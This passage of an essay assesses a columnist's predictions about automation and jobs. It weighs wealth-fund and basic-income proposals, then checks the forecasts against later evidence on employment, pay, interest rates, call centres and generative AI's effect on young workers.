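Suppose a company worth £1bn owes £10m in tax. Its shareholders' stake is worth £990m whether the company pays in cash, which leaves them all of a £990m company, or in shares, which leaves them 99% of a £1bn company. If it pays in shares, the fund owns the other 1%, and after ten such years would own more than 9%. Paying in shares leaves the company more money to invest, but the Treasury has less to spend on schools and hospitals unless the scrip tax is added to existing taxes, a choice IPPR left open.

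Two months after Elliott's column, IPPR published a fuller plan, *Give £10,000 universal minimum inheritance to all 25-year-olds* (2018), with payments starting in 2030 for people born in the UK. Roberts, in *We need a Citizens' Wealth Fund so everyone shares in economic growth*, put the fund's value by then at £186bn. IPPR assumed that a well-run fund could earn about 4.5% a year above inflation, which would be about £8.4bn a year, or £125 for each of 67 million people. That is too little to replace anyone's wages, though a fund of this size can give young adults a useful lump sum.

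The main objection is that a government with debts could use the money to repay them, or could tax people less. Sam Dumitriu of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, told the wealth magazine Spear's that a country worried about low investment should cut taxes on investment. Elliott had used much the same reasoning against the robot tax. But he could consistently oppose that tax and accept a tax on profits, because a robot tax makes machines more expensive relative to workers, while a profits tax applies however the company earned its profits.

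Supporters of the fund reply that the public accounts include assets as well as debt. Social Europe's *Create Social Wealth Funds!* argued that Britain had sold about £200bn of public assets since the mid-1980s, and that a fund holding them would have grown into a significant part of the economy. This is a good argument against selling assets and spending the proceeds, but a weaker one against repaying debt, because the fund is then the better choice only if its investments earn more than the government pays in interest. Over several decades they probably would, but the government has to be willing to keep the investments through a stock market crash.

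In July 2024 the new Labour government launched a £7.3bn National Wealth Fund which, despite its name, does not pay citizens a dividend. Li and Aweke describe it as sharing the risk of expensive infrastructure projects to attract private investors.

### Basic income

Elliott was also sympathetic to a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen whether or not they work. In 2016 he had called redistribution insufficient rather than undesirable, so this does not contradict his third myth.

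The most serious objection to a basic income is its cost. Paying £100 a week to 50 million adults would take £260bn a year before any savings on existing benefits. That is close to IPPR's figure of £290bn for annual pay in automatable jobs, which also rests on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Lansley and McCann, in *Citizen's wealth funds, a citizen's dividend and basic income*, replied that a country could start with a small annual dividend from a wealth fund and build up to a weekly income. They would finance the fund with a tax on wealth and a one-off government bond. At IPPR's rate of return, however, the fund would need assets of nearly £6 trillion to produce £260bn a year. Building it up would take several generations, so the plan would do little for somebody who loses a job to a machine next year.

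Other critics worry about how a basic income would affect work. In an article from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, the writer imagined that America had introduced a basic income in 1900, when 11.1 million of its 27.6 million workers were in farming. The writer argued that as machines took over the farms, millions of people would have stopped working instead of moving to factories, leaving the country with fewer cars and washing machines. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, wrote that work gives people purpose and relationships, and that cash-transfer trials had not increased employment.

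A failure to increase employment is a much milder problem than millions of people giving up work, and few would give up work for £100 a week. If Elliott was right that the future held plenty of badly paid jobs, a modest basic income would mostly top up low wages, and people could afford to turn down the worst offers. In early 2026 the British investment minister, Lord Stockwood, said that ministers were considering a basic income for workers in industries threatened by AI, according to Fortune (2026). A payment limited to those workers would cost far less than a universal one.

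### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Elliott wrote about AI and jobs twice in the months that followed. He published "The AI industrial revolution puts middle-class workers under threat this time" in February 2023 and "AI will end the west's weak productivity and low growth" on 7 April.

Much of the April column repeated earlier material, including the Luddites and Moravec's paradox, which he again illustrated with the need for a human to clear away the chess pieces. He still expected the jobs that AI destroyed to pay better than the ones it created, such as those in social care. He had little doubt that AI would raise productivity, but he expected this to take time because workers were cheap, machines were expensive, and companies had already spent heavily on their existing systems.

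He no longer predicted a net gain in jobs, as he had in August 2017, but he didn't predict a net loss either. He asked what would happen if AI destroyed more jobs than it created, if a handful of technology companies took all the gains, or if the new jobs paid less than the old ones. "What if it is different this time?" he wrote, and answered that it might well be. He didn't say which of these outcomes he thought most likely, though later in the column he predicted that, as things stood, the gains would be highly concentrated.

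His claim that this would be a break with the past is weaker. He wrote that earlier machines had moved people from badly paid work into better jobs, as when farm hands went into factories. But in January 2017 he had written that the last wave of machines destroyed well-paid factory jobs, which would put the break decades before ChatGPT.

He ended by asking for "3Rs": global regulation of AI, retraining and redistribution. He mentioned neither the wealth fund nor basic income, and he didn't explain why governments that had broken their promise to retrain people in the 1990s would keep it now. It is also unclear what they should retrain people to do. If AI takes over an insurance analyst's work and the vacancies are in social care, the analyst can retrain as a carer but will earn less unless the government pays carers much more than it does now.

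## Whether the fears and his own predictions held up

Elliott made his clearest predictions in an August 2017 column. He expected more jobs and worse pay, and thought wage inflation and interest rates would stay low. He was right about the number of jobs, at least until generative AI arrived, and wrong about wage inflation and interest rates. It is harder to say whether the jobs got worse.

### Employment after 2013

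Costa and Yu (2022) looked at Britain in *Adopt, adapt and improve*, a study for the Resolution Foundation and the London School of Economics. They were writing about halfway through the twenty years that, on their reading, Frey and Osborne's estimate covered. The share of 16- to 64-year-olds in work had risen every year from 2013 until the pandemic, reaching 76.3% in early 2020. In earlier decades it had tended to peak at about 73%. In the United States, the number of people on payrolls outside farming rose from about 136 million in 2013 to about 158 million in 2025.

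Rising employment doesn't show that the at-risk estimates were wrong. Suppose machines could do 10 million of a country's 30 million jobs. If firms automate 2 million of them while the rest of the economy adds 3 million, employment rises by a million, even though machines could have done all 10 million. British firms had also installed very few robots. Costa and Yu counted 0.66 for every thousand workers in 2019, compared with 3.07 in Spain. The British figure is about a fifth of the density Elliott had quoted in 2018, presumably because the two counts cover different workers. PwC's estimate was for the early 2030s, so it can't be tested yet.

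But this defence limits the estimate's usefulness, because an estimate compatible with any level of employment can't be used to predict employment.

A better test is whether the occupations at high risk did worse than the others. Costa and Yu compared the ten British occupations with the lowest automation scores to the fifteen with the highest, using scores that the ONS had derived from Frey and Osborne's. Between 2013 and 2019 the low-risk group, which included doctors and teachers, generally grew faster. But the number of car washers rose by 38% and kitchen assistants by 18%, according to the Resolution Foundation, although both jobs were supposedly among the easiest to automate. The comparison is a little more favourable to Frey and Osborne than Coelli and Borland's assessment, but 25 occupations at the extremes make it a fairly easy test to pass.

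Over a longer period, the evidence that machines hurt some workers is stronger. Costa and Yu used scores that the economist Michael Webb had built by matching the text of patents to descriptions of occupations. If many robot patents describe tasks that crane drivers perform, for instance, crane drivers get a high robot score. Between 1981 and 2019, pay in the British jobs most exposed to robots grew by 10 percentage points less than in the least exposed. The Resolution Foundation added that employment in the most exposed jobs fell by roughly 50% on average. That figure seems to come from a chart of each occupation's share of total employment, *s*, which uses an unusual measure of change:

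change = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / ½(*s*₁ + *s*₂)

On this scale a drop from 5% of the workforce to 3% counts as −50%, although most people would call it a 40% fall. Total employment grew over the period, so the number of workers fell by even less.

Costa and Yu then looked at places instead of occupations. They estimated how many robots each of 232 local labour markets had received between 1995 and 2019, based on its mix of industries. Local firms might buy robots because they are short of workers, which would confuse cause and effect. Costa and Yu therefore used robot adoption in six other European countries to isolate the part of the increase that did not depend on British conditions. For a given increase in exposure to robots, manufacturing jobs as a share of the local population fell by 0.9 percentage points, while other jobs rose by 2.3. The net gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.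 A simple regression without the European adjustment finds no manufacturing loss, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

Still, machines removed factory work and other work replaced it, roughly as Elliott expected in 2017. Costa and Yu also agreed with his 2018 argument that Britain suffered more from low investment and low productivity than from too much automation. But they said it was too early to judge AI, and their data end three years before ChatGPT. The modest effects of robots and office software over that decade are poor evidence about the effects of AI that can write software.

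### Middle-paid work and the labour share

Elliott's more distinctive claim was that the new jobs would be worse. Costa and Yu found that middle-paid British jobs were the most exposed to software, and that employment grew more slowly in occupations with high exposure. Pay grew fastest in occupations with medium exposure and more slowly at both extremes. The British evidence up to 2019 therefore meets only half of ISER's test, which requires both the number and the relative wages of mid-skill workers to fall.

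American evidence from after 2017 fits his predictions less well. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that the labour market had stopped polarising. Middle-paid occupations continued to lose share of employment, as Elliott expected, but low-paid ones were now losing share too, and the growth was in highly paid work. Employment in low-paid services, which had been central to his case, had stalled. These figures don't follow individuals either, but across the economy as a whole, jobs such as dog walking were not replacing jobs such as analyst.

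The British government also raised pay in the worst jobs. The legal minimum for adults rose 63%, from £7.50 an hour when Elliott wrote his August 2017 column to £12.21 in April 2025, while prices rose by about a third. Joshi's example, in which a displaced manufacturer's pay halves, does not include a minimum wage. Elliott would probably not mind this correction, since he had always thought politics affected how workers fared.

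His April 2023 prediction that the gains from AI would be highly concentrated looks better. Employee pay and benefits make up a low share of US gross domestic income by post-war standards.

The labour share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than total income, even if pay is rising. This measure also leaves out the self-employed and counts the wear and tear of equipment as part of income. Computers lose value quickly, so when firms buy a lot of them, the workers' share can fall even if profits after replacing the machines have not risen. The data-centre boom may therefore be holding the share down. The American labour share had also been drifting down for decades before AI chatbots went on sale. The low share fits Elliott's fear, but it cannot show how much of the fall is due to AI.

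### Pay growth and interest rates

When Elliott predicted low interest rates in August 2017, the Bank of England's rate was 0.25%. By August 2023 it was 5.25%, and annual growth in pay excluding bonuses had risen from about 2% to nearly 8%. The US Federal Reserve's rate went from just over 1% to more than 5%.

Much of this was bad luck. The pandemic disrupted supply chains and took people out of the workforce, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 sharply raised the price of gas. British inflation reached 11.1% that October. Workers asked for higher pay because prices had risen, but for much of 2022 and early 2023 prices still rose faster than pay. A forecaster who said in 2017 that workers would struggle to get ahead would have been partly right, even though wage growth before inflation was strong.

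But the prediction about wages was already failing before the pandemic. By the summer of 2019 British unemployment was below 4% and pay was growing at close to 4% a year, about twice the rate of two years earlier and well ahead of inflation. Employers were paying more to attract scarce workers, in line with the Phillips curve. Elliott had thought automation might have broken this relationship, but it seems more likely that the relationship was slow to reappear after the financial crisis.

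As a crude estimate, the pandemic, energy prices and other events after 2019 explain up to two-thirds of the rise in annual pay growth between the 2017 column and the 2023 peak. Pay growth rose by about 6 percentage points over that period, and about 2 of those points had come by 2019. On interest rates, Elliott can be excused almost entirely, because the Bank's rate was still only 0.75% when the pandemic began.

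Some of what happened after 2019 was foreseeable, though. Britain had voted to leave the EU a year before Elliott's column, and a smaller supply of European workers probably raised pay in jobs such as lorry driving. Interest rates also stayed above their old level after the energy shock faded, and were still 4% in August 2025.

### Shops, lorries, hospitals and call centres

Elliott began his 2018 column with Amazon Go, a checkout-free shop that no longer exists. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops because it had not found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". An analyst told Axios that neither chain had given shoppers a clear reason to choose it (*Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores as it expands Whole Foods*, 2026).

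Although the shops failed, Amazon says that over 360 sites belonging to other companies, in five countries, now use the technology. One is a hospital cafeteria where the wait fell from 25 minutes to three. These sites have long queues and hurried customers, so removing the checkout is worth paying for. It evidently wasn't worth paying for in an ordinary grocery shop, even though the machines could do the job.

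Even so, shop workers were right to worry. Deming and his colleagues found that American retail sales employment had fallen by a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Elliott had named the right company but expected a different invention to cause the job losses.

People in the 2010s also expected machines to take driving jobs. Britain had 283,000 lorry drivers at the end of 2025, 1% more than four years earlier, according to trans.info's *UK lorry driver shortage is now bigger productivity barrier than costs*. Their hourly pay had risen by 19.1% to £16.23, slightly less than prices had. In spring 2026 only 56.2% of firms with lorries said they had enough drivers, trans.info reported in *UK logistics confidence rebounds, but half of hauliers short of drivers*. The trade's immediate problem is age, as 61.6% of drivers are 45 or over and only 4.2% are under 25. But British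 hauliers cannot yet buy fleets of driverless lorries, so we can infer little from these figures about what will happen to drivers' jobs when they can.

Radiologists are a better test because hospitals already use AI in their work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* covers every radiology department in the UK, and 75% of them now use AI. More than half use it to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those say it has made no difference to their workload. The number of radiologists has grown by 3.9% a year over the past five years, and the number of complex scans by 5.9%.

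The College calculates that the country has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. It represents radiologists and wants the government to train more of them, and its figure is an estimate of what patients need, not a count of vacancies. Tight budgets led 38% of departments to freeze recruitment in 2025, but departments still needed the work done and spent £362m that year on outsourcing and temporary cover. In 2017 the National Review writer had wondered what radiologists would earn once software could read scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the average radiologist in the United States earned $571,000 in 2025.

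Call centres look much more like what Elliott feared. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. They then stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing, which makes a general slump an unlikely explanation.

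Revelio also tracked where workers went. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reached technical support, software and similar work, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Elliott's mechanism, because it follows the displaced workers.

The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. But that industry does much more than answer telephones, so it could grow while call centres shrink. AI may also be moving calls abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when software smooths over language differences.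 The global decline began in rich countries, which is consistent with this. A decline there is bad news for the towns in the North and Midlands of England that replaced their lost factories with call centres.

### Generative AI and young workers

The most detailed evidence on generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

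They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed quintile. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their starting level instead of 89%:

1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

The study's main finding is a 19% shortfall, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

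The 19% measures a gap between young people's employment in exposed and unexposed jobs, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. If a graduate who would have become a programmer works in a warehouse instead, exposed employment falls by one and unexposed employment rises by one. Both changes widen the gap, although nobody is out of work. Total employment for the age group fell by only 1.9%. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than sacking them in unusual numbers.

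Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause, but they rule out some rival explanations fairly convincingly. The gap remains when they drop technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and does not appear where they mostly use it to help them work. Education is harder to rule out. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile did 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this difference to 9 points, and further controls reduce it to 8 points, which chance could explain.

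That could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates. It could also mean that AI is best at the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but 19% is more likely to overstate its effect than understate it.

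Other researchers have looked for a wider effect and found little. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when personal computers and the internet arrived. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. These results don't contradict the Stanford ones, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and could do badly without changing the total much. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far longer tasks unaided.

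The findings support Elliott's warning, in his February 2023 column, that AI threatened middle-class workers. The exposed jobs include software development and customer service, and the people missing out are often graduates, whom he had singled out as early as January 2017. He did not foresee that age would matter so much. Moravec's paradox does not explain why a 24-year-old analyst should be in more danger than a 45-year-old who does the same reasoning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from years of practice, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

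The study gives less support to his prediction about pay. Base pay in the exposed occupations has barely changed, and employers have adjusted by hiring less. But payroll records show only the wages of people who were hired. Elliott's argument depends most on the pay of the graduates who weren't, and the study does not follow them. Young people's employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 10%, so some of these graduates may be working there, perhaps as waiters.
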